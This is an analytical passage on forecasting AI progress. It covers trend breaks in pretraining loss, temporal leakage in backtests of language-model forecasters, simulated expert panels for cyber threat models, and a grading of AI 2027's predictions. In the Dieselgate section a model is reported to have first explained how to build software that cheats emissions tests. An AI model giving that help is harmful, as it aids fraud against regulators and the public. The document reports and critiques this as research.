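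In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own files that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data, meeting at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the trend of the previous three years would have predicted a fall of 0.017 over the next nine months, far less than the 0.117 given by the new line.

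The analysts chose the date of the break in hindsight to fit the data, and two joined lines always fit at least as well as one. The freedom to choose the date is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change by itself. Measurement problems are a more serious possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, starting with GPT-4o in 2024. If the figures don't correct for this, the earlier trend may look flatter than it was, but a change in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

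People also disagree about why loss fell so steeply. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research and unused computing power at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the trend should flatten again. Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up the research itself, in which case the fall should continue or accelerate. The two explanations fit the 2026 data equally well but imply different results for 2027. Loss should fall by about another 0.16 that year if the steep trend continues, but by much closer to 0.02 if it was a one-off.

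Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, while time horizons went from minutes to hours. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes his company's loss curve. A forecaster who relied on loss alone in 2025 would have expected very little progress.

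According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds a break in the trend for the loss of OpenAI's models but none in two broad indices of capability. To explain the gap, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whether progress has accelerated therefore depends on the measure. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth that had been less of a target for reinforcement learning. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

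### Good fits, opposite forecasts

The time-horizon curves can be compared on a result that came after METR first published its trend. In March 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, at about 50 minutes. The first three rows below start from that figure. The last row uses Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, which has a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

| Curve | February 2026 | February 2029 |
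|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 2.6 hours | 97 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6 hours | 3,400 hours |
| First doubling in five months, each later one 10% shorter | 4.6 hours | Over a billion hours |
| Sigmoid | About 3 hours | About 3.3 hours |

The seven-month exponential and the sigmoid give completely different long-run forecasts, but their predictions for February 2026 differ by less than half an hour. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. Both curves fall well below that interval, though the comparison is rough because METR used a revised set of tasks. The result is evidence against the seven-month rate and this particular ceiling, but it does little to show whether growth will level off, because a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling would have fit the estimate.

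Only the four-month curve falls within the interval, but it has an advantage because much of the evidence for that rate comes from systems released during 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A forecaster who kept switching to the latest rate would have done better than one who kept the original, but would also have been refitting the model as the results came in.

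When several curves fit the past about equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, so the fit gives readers little reason to favor one over another. Their forecasts differ because each curve assumes something different about future growth: a constant rate, a ceiling, or ever shorter doubling times. Forecasters have to defend these assumptions on other grounds, such as how much computing power companies can buy or whether reinforcement learning will keep working. A forecaster who publishes only the curve with the smallest error hides the assumption behind it. Publishing all of them, with a probability for each, would show readers how much of the forecast comes from the data.

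Most of the dated forecasts here were too low, including Kwa and colleagues' seven-month rate, Cotra's two medians, the Cybench figures and the AI Futures Model's speed-up. This doesn't justify shortening every new timeline, because *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve and the best-designed forecast for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Choosing a correction because it would have improved past forecasts is also hindsight tuning, so any such correction needs testing on new results, preferably at dates when the rival curves are far enough apart for METR's measurements to distinguish them.

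## Backtests of simulators and forecasters built on language models

Analysts can backtest a growth curve by leaving out every measurement after a chosen date, but they can't do this with a language model that has already been trained. Text up to the end of 2024 includes reports of what happened in 2023, so a model trained on it may only be repeating those reports when it seems to predict 2023. Researchers call it temporal leakage when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster. It can affect AI forecasters, simulators of a decision's consequences, and threat models that take their numbers from simulated experts.

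### Instructions to forget

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The model could give the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on certain past dates, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% of the later ones. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were few such quarters.

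The stock-market predictor cay also contained later data, but Welch and Goyal could remove them by re-estimating its coefficients. A language model's training data can let later events affect its answer even when the input contains no later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the article might call its tone optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might call it negative. Leakage can therefore distort judgements about tone or risk as well as forecasts.

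Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried the same kind of instruction on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff and others after every cutoff. The models scored much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap on average. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training data contain far more about elections than about company results.

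Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek's training data but not GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek had the better Brier score (0.136 against 0.204), although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that could not have been in either model's training data (0.23 against 0.21). This is good evidence that the late-2024 questions were not simply easy, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek had memorised the answers, because its training data also included ordinary background news from those months.

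Reading a model's stated reasoning does not reliably catch leakage. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written explanations did not refer to anything after the pretended date. Yet these models had a larger gap between old and new questions than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

### The Dieselgate check

Sun and colleagues tried hiding the case from the model instead of instructing the model to ignore it. Their simulator lists events that could follow from a language model's advice. To show that it captures real outcomes, they used the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal (Dieselgate). Volkswagen's cars ran software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test.

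Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt in which the leader of a car-engineering team asks for help with software of this kind. They left out the year and all historical names so that the model would not retrieve what it had learned about the case. The model's first answer explained how to build the software. The simulator then projected a regulatory investigation and a public outcry, and after receiving this feedback the model advised strongly against the plan. Sun and colleagues conclude that the projected consequences match real events.

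Removing the names does little to hide the case, because the request still describes the fraud and few other schemes resemble it. Sun and colleagues made their projections with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, after years of news coverage, court cases and books about Volkswagen. The model could have recalled the investigation, or it could have reasoned that regulators tend to investigate companies that cheat on tests. Either would produce the same output, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't distinguish recall from reasoning.

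Sun and colleagues also knew that the case had ended badly when they chose it. A simulator that projected a scandal after every business decision would have passed the same check. A better test would mix decisions that led to scandals with similar ones that did not, all made after the model's training cutoff.

Other attempts to hide a case's identity from a model have had mixed results. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors in which placeholders replaced every name, number, place and date. The model correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from remarks about shipping delays and a large order. It also identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

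Masking seems to work better when the material has fewer distinctive details. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that trade shares, tested whether ten leading models could identify the share and date from masked market data. The best model named the right share in five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the share and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time. A model could still benefit from recognising a general period, such as a market crash, without identifying the share.

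Masking also removes information that an honest forecaster would use. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that a recent model went from full confidence in some widely reported claims from 2020 to rejecting them once the names were hidden. To find out how much of the drop came from the model no longer recalling the outcomes, the study repeated the procedure on GPT-2, which was trained before the outcomes were known. GPT-2's loss of confidence estimates the effect of missing information, and any further loss in the newer model estimates the effect of memory. This comparison is imperfect because hiding names may push the newer model towards answering "false" and GPT-2 towards "true".

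*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) found that a trading strategy based on GPT-3.5's reading of headlines earned more when company names were removed, even over years covered by the training data. The model's general associations with a company apparently interfered with its assessment of the news. If a score stays the same after names are masked, leakage may therefore have raised the original score by about as much as this interference lowered it.

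### Questions and searches that give away the answer

The questions in a backtest can also reveal their own answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the answer is already known in 2035, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040.

The same thing happens when researchers collect old questions and keep only those that have resolved. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues published a set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. That question could not have resolved to "no" by January 2024, so its presence in the set shows that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set had resolved early in this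 way, and that at least 10% of those in another set were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different fault. Their wording can reveal the outcome, because newspapers report what happened and rarely mention what didn't. On yes-or-no questions from one such set, simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. One question, which nobody would have thought to ask in October, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific in this way, though they admit this is subjective.

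Many forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers limit the search to pages from before the pretended date. Paleka and colleagues found that such limits often fail:

- A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page mentioning its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. The page carried a January date.
- A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article may well be old, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
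- A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A filter can remove pages with the wrong date but can't easily correct the ranking of the rest, because later events have influenced which old pages today's search engine ranks highly. An older or much simpler search method would avoid this but would also find less.

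Training cutoffs are also imprecise. Companies publish them to warn users about outdated answers, and later stages of training can add newer material. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

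Even with no leakage, testing forecasters on questions from a single period of history rewards gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that could go either way. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly scores either 0 or 1. This is much worse on average, but if ten forecasters each pick a winner independently, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score and top the ranking.

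### Skill, recency and leakage

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that it remembers the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can't serve as a test for leakage.

A backtest score can be divided into three parts. Skill is the ability to forecast from legitimate information, which is what the tester wants to measure. Recency is the advantage of having fresh background information, which is also legitimate. A model trained up to June has more information about the world in July than about the world in the following March. Leakage is information about the outcome itself. Recency and leakage both depend on the training cutoff, so a fall in accuracy after that date could come from either.

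To test the check, Zhang and Stadie used five leading models and only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier scores with those of human crowds. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061. They therefore failed the check even though, if the stated cutoffs are right, they could not have memorised any answers.

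The proof behind this is short. For questions that resolved before the cutoff,

observed Brier score = honest Brier score − leakage

where the honest score is what the model would have got from legitimate information alone. The tester sees only the left-hand side. Suppose it averages 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after. The honest score before the cutoff could have been 0.15, with recency explaining the whole difference and no leakage. It could equally have been 0.25, with leakage of 0.10. Without further assumptions, leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85, since an honest Brier score can't exceed 1. More questions would make the 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is clean.

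### How much a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an answer outright to benefit from leakage. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete recall). The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, and the Brier score squares it. If b0 is the honest Brier score, the score with leakage is b0 × (1 − w)², so leakage improves it by

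b0 − b0(1 − w)² = b0·w(2 − w)

Suppose a forecaster without leaked information would give an event a 30% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score without leakage, b0, is then (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the leaked outcome gets a weight of w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 65% and the score falls to (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. That drop is three quarters of the improvement that full leakage (w = 1) would produce.

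| w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The improvement also depends on b0, so leakage matters most for surprising outcomes, which are usually the ones people most want an AI risk model to predict. Suppose ten answers are fully leaked in a backtest of 100 questions. If the forecaster would have given those ten outcomes a 90% chance without leakage, the leak improves the average Brier score by only 0.001. If it would have given them a 30% chance, the improvement is 0.049. The contamination rate is 10% in both cases, but only the second result is badly distorted.

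Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, including news-style documents that stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions, but removed those outcomes from the second copy's documents. The leaks improved the Brier score by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model absorbed less of the leaked information. The formula also doesn't account for misleading leaks, such as an early news report that turned out to be wrong.

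### A jump at the cutoff, or a clean model

A backtest alone is not enough to measure leakage, and Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to do it. One is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. Background knowledge goes stale gradually, so without leakage, questions that resolve just after the cutoff should be about as hard as those that resolve just before. The model can have memorised answers only to the earlier questions, so if accuracy without leakage changes smoothly through the cutoff, any jump there is due to leakage.

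This test needs an accurate cutoff date, and it measures leakage only near that date. It can also miss some leakage, because people keep writing about an event for months and the training data may contain little about events from the last few weeks before the cutoff. Leakage then declines gradually toward the cutoff, so the jump there is smaller than the leakage on older questions.

The other option is to compare the model with a clean one, whose training data ended before any of the test questions resolved. In an invented example, the suspect model's average Brier score is 0.14 on questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.19 and 0.23 on the same two sets. The suspect model's score worsened by 0.06 and the clean model's by 0.04, so the estimated leakage is 0.02 and the suspect model's corrected score for the first set is 0.16.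 This estimate assumes that without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount, even if one model is more accurate overall.

That assumption is demanding because a weak model may gain almost nothing from fresh knowledge, and the leakage estimate will then include the stronger model's gain from that knowledge. Zhang and Stadie demonstrate this with a recent Qwen model. They found no significant leakage when they compared it with GPT-5, chosen in advance as the closest match, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even GPT-5 failed one of their checks on whether the two models' scores moved in parallel.

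The jump test, run on four leading models with two others for comparison, showed no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. A separate comparison between GPT-5.5 and forecasts that related models had made in real time showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions in that comparison resolved before the cutoff, so the estimate is less secure than the interval suggests. On a set of dated programming problems where other researchers had already documented leakage, the test correctly detected jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs and at no other date.

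The negative results rule out only large leaks, because most of these tests would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.05, and some would miss one of 0.1. The two models that Li and colleagues tested on unseen questions differed by 0.02, so a leak too small for these tests to detect could easily reverse a ranking.

### Checking each claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to stop leaks during the forecast. Their system, TimeSPEC, works in five steps:

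1. A language model searches for pages from before the pretended date and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one first became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again for older evidence and writes a new draft.
4. The checker examines the new draft in the same way.
5. The model makes a final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

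They also measure how much of the reasoning behind a forecast is leaked, giving more weight to claims that move the forecast further. These are the results for one model, Qwen3.5-35B, on questions that resolved before its cutoff:

| Method | Leaked share of the reasoning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| The same, with the model reviewing its own answer | 1.6% | 0.201 |
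| Date-limited search | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

Search made the forecasts more accurate but more than doubled the leakage. TimeSPEC removed most of the leakage and kept about two thirds of the gain in accuracy. The lost third may have come from leaks, or the checker may have rejected some legitimate evidence. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, date-limited search still gave leaked shares of 17% to 19% in all three models tested. The models could not have memorized these outcomes, so the leaks must have come from the search results, which supports the complaint by Paleka and colleagues.

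TimeSPEC can check only a model's written output. In the last step, the prompt contains only approved claims, but the model was still trained on later text, so it can give more weight to claims that point towards the outcome it learned in training. Li and colleagues' finding that clean explanations coexist with leaked knowledge applies here too, so the leaked share of 1.8% is probably an underestimate.

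### Invented worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests a model on newly generated game worlds, whose futures can't be in its training data. The worlds come from Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The game's own programs play 60 turns, and the forecaster then gets a report on the state of the world. The questions concern turns 90 to 270, such as whether a certain civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The computer then plays on and scores the answers immediately.

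On 4,655 yes-or-no questions, the average Brier scores of nine selected models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forecaster with no information would score 0.25 by answering 50% every time, and some of the models did worse. The models made almost no errors on questions about the current turn, so they could read the reports. Their accuracy fell on questions about turns further ahead, as it should in a real test of forecasting.

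Invented worlds also allow tests that are impossible with historical data. Lee and colleagues can copy a saved game, give one civilisation 500 extra gold, and play out both versions to score a forecast of what the gold would change. Nobody can rerun the 2024 elections without the safeguards against deepfakes. In invented worlds, researchers can also produce many rare disasters instead of waiting for them. In a related analysis of the game's treasuries, about half the outcomes at the longest horizons were lower than a model had predicted with only a 10% chance. A risk model with that fault would badly underestimate the chance of a collapse.

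It is uncertain how far these results apply outside the game. Across 30 models, rankings in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on a benchmark of real events, so doing well in one is only a moderate guide to the other. The 4,655 questions come from just 11 worlds, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. The opponents also follow fixed rules, unlike criminals or governments, who adapt.

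The other way to rule out memory is to ask models about real events before they happen. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting models' estimates of US economic indicators before the official figures come out. This is the cleanest test available, and the wait is short for monthly statistics, but a model that forecasts several years ahead will be obsolete before anyone can score its forecast.

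### Experts simulated by language models

For eight of the nine cyberattack scenarios in the SaferAI threat models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, who estimated how AI would change each factor. Nobody has measured these effects, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes, but there is also nothing to score its estimates against.

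Murray and colleagues therefore used four indirect tests. They checked whether the simulated experts could:

- tell from a description how long human teams had taken to solve a hacking task
- estimate a larger benefit to attackers from AI that solves harder tasks
- adjust sensibly when attackers became more skilled or defences stronger
- follow the same trends as human experts

Only the first of these compares an estimate with a measured fact. The solve times were already public, so the model may have seen them in training.

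For ransomware attacks on small firms, where nine human experts also gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower, by up to 70%. A threat model multiplies these factors, so being 70% lower on two of them makes the total 11 times smaller. In some cases, the increases in total risk calculated from the two groups' estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would benefit attackers less, although the prompt specified that it could do everything the weaker one could. A reviewer can spot this error without outcome data.

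Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels on similar quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, showed a panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing number. On three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Two of the three benchmarks came out after both models' training cutoffs, so the panels can't simply have memorised those results.

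When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, most of the accuracy disappeared. On Cybench, the correlation between estimates and true rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The correlation can turn negative because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that estimates near that average will tend to be too low when the true rate is high. Lorenz and Fritz take the fall as a sign that the panels respond to evidence. It also means that the panels depended heavily on prior information about particular AI systems. Threat models need estimates for systems that don't exist yet and that outperform current ones. Much less information will be available about those systems, and on one benchmark the largest error was for an agent that outperformed all the others shown to the panel.

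Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with their own simulated panels. The panels' estimates of the ransom's size were far below the human ones because most of the simulated experts had multiplied the ransom by the chance that the victim pays, as their written reasons showed. The question was not meant to include that chance. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Clarifying an ambiguous question is reasonable, but they did it after seeing the human answers, so the new agreement is accommodation, not a second test. A similar misunderstanding would have been harder to notice in the eight SaferAI scenarios without a human panel.

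Agreement with people is also a weak standard when people disagree. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists calibration against real outcomes as an unresolved problem for simulated experts, and notes that the human baseline is itself uncertain because groups of experts disagree.

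### Simulators of harm

Apart from the Dieselgate case, Sun and colleagues validated their simulator by measuring how much it improved a language model's answers. For each projected event, a model plays groups of people the event would affect, such as small business owners, and describes their concerns. The original model then revises its advice. GPT-4o judged the results on 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks. The revised answers beat answers from several models debating each other in 92%, 76% and 54% of the comparisons. A frightening but false projection could also make the advice more cautious, so these wins are not evidence that the projected events were likely.

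Sun and colleagues also tested whether the simulator helps a model recognise requests that could cause indirect harm, and they report an improvement of over 20%. However, the people who labelled those requests started from consequences written by a language model, which gave an advantage to a method that also has a language model write out consequences. When Sun and colleagues sorted the errors in the simulator's event chains, 72% were faults of cause and effect, which a simulator most needs to get right.

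*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) evaluates the risks suggested by a network of simulated people against 244 risks of AI chatbot companions that regular users had listed in eight workshops. This comparison suits a brainstorming tool because it shows whether the simulation produces the same risks as people do. It provides no evidence about which of those risks will occur, or how often.

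Simulators that do produce probabilities can look more precise than they are. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes running an AI system's decision rule through many randomly generated futures and blocking it if unacceptable outcomes are too frequent. If 100 of 10,000 runs end badly, the estimated risk is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. But that margin covers only random variation between runs. If the program that generates the futures makes attacks half as common as they really are, the true risk may be nearer 2%, and more runs would not reveal the mistake.

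Sun and colleagues' design would be easy to test properly because the simulator already gives each event a timescale. Someone could take 50 company decisions announced this month, have the simulator list specific events with a probability and a deadline for each, and publish the list. After six months, a grader could score the short-term forecasts against a naive benchmark, such as how often similar events followed similar decisions in the past. Many of the decisions would lead to nothing remarkable, so a simulator that predicts a scandal every time would score badly.

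## Scorecards for published AI scenarios

A fair test of a simulator would compare a dated list of predicted events with what happened. Several people have already done this for written scenarios. Grading a scenario is harder than scoring a single forecast because a scenario contains dozens of predictions, and the grader has to decide which to include, how to grade each one, and how to combine the grades.

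*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain to the end of 2027. It attaches dates and numbers to much of the story, which gives graders many claims to check, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

### The pace multiplier

In February 2026, two members of the group graded their predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They used a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality is moving at the scenario's speed and 0.5 if it is moving at half that speed. For example, if a company's revenue doubles in six months in the scenario and in ten months in reality, the multiplier is 6/10, or 0.6. Their headline figure for measurable quantities was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

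The group graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging these grades by category gives 58% to 66%, while taking the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, so counting each of those seven predictions separately raises the score. If all seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged only 53%.

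The choice matters because the group uses the pace to date what comes next. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those two numbers by the pace gives new dates:

| Average used | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure by category | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
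| Headline | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of the predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of the predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project says it prefers to weight its predictions by category because it is most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, not how much companies will buy. This is a good reason, but its scenario contained no rule for weighting predictions, so the group had to choose one after the results were in. The method it chose lowered its own score, which makes vanity an unlikely motive. However, the group's timelines had lengthened by then, and a low score fitted its newer views. Readers who disagree with the weighting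 can apply their own, because the group published all the grades.

The same result can also leave very different impressions depending on whether it is stated as a pace or a delay. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind the scenario. A one-month delay after six months is a pace of 5/6, or 83%, close to the most generous row of the table. This is higher than 65% partly because the paper graded fewer predictions, one of them against a repaired version of OSWorld. At a pace of 65%, the delay would be two months after half a year and more than eight months after two years.

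### Where the prediction starts

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate had grown at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The higher figure uses a trajectory from their April 2025 timelines model, and the lower one uses the curve on a graph they had shared with readers, which contained an error.

The graph is the better choice for the prediction, because people saw it and could have acted on it. The model produces many trajectories, and the group chose a central one from those in which AI outperforms the best programmers in March 2027. Comparing outcomes with that trajectory is still useful for diagnosing the model. If the time horizon is one of the 15 predictions and all have equal weight, switching curves changes the mean by only 2.5 percentage points. But many readers follow time horizons more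 closely than anything else in the scenario, and they would draw opposite conclusions from "on pace" and "a third too slow".

The group gave the prediction for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, a grade of 17%, but that grade depends on an estimate the group later revised. A prediction can get such a low grade even when progress is as fast as predicted. In an invented example, a scenario starts with AI making research 1.30 times as fast and predicts 1.60 by the end of the year. Later evidence suggests that the true figure rose from 1.05 to 1.35, also a rise of 0.30.

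| Starting point | Actual gain / predicted gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1.30 | 0.05 / 0.30 | 17% |
| Revised estimate, 1.05 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 100% |

The AI Futures Project made its original estimate before METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025 but graded the scenario against the original one. In a reply to a reader, it called the resulting grade arguably too harsh.

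The number was easy to misread. The blog Second Thoughts took it to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the line had about the expected slope but was lower. Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would normally mean 83% of the predicted pace. A forecaster could avoid the confusion by grading the level and the growth separately. In the invented example, the forecast level was too high by 0.25 and the forecast growth was exactly right.

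Averages can also hide differences. The group's 80% grade for money averaged the grades for revenue and company valuations. Lifland put the valuations grade at 44%, so the revenue grade must have been about 116%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for disclosing both the wrong curve and the revised starting estimate. Few readers would have noticed if they had reported 1.04 for time horizons and measured uplift from the lower starting estimate.

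### The revised grades

In July 2026, the group wrote in a note added to the February post that the pace now looked more like 75%. The next month, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them.

Some of the increase was real, since AI companies' revenue had kept growing quickly. But the list of predictions had also changed. The AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also graded uplift twice, once for publicly available AI and once for the companies' internal systems.

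Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it is a problem for judging the group's accuracy because it removes one of the group's clearest misses, on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark. The dropped predictions about computing power had mostly been on pace, so the net effect could have raised or lowered the overall figure. Regrading the old list with the new data would show how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress.

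The group predicted that a particular survey would show the public becoming more concerned with AI, but the survey showed no change. Although the group wondered whether another measure would have been better, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, it still reported the prediction as its biggest error.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. After 19 months, that is a pace of 24/19, or about 126%. A closely related quantity had been graded at 17% nine months earlier. The calculation relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR stressed that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the estimate, so a grade based on it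 deserves less confidence than one for revenue.

### Adding a naive benchmark

A pace of 65% doesn't show whether the scenario was more accurate than a very simple forecast. For SWE-bench Verified, the test is easy to run. The best score was 72% at the start, the scenario had it reaching 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5%. The scenario missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. With squared errors, the skill score is

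1 − 10.5²/2.5² ≈ −16.6

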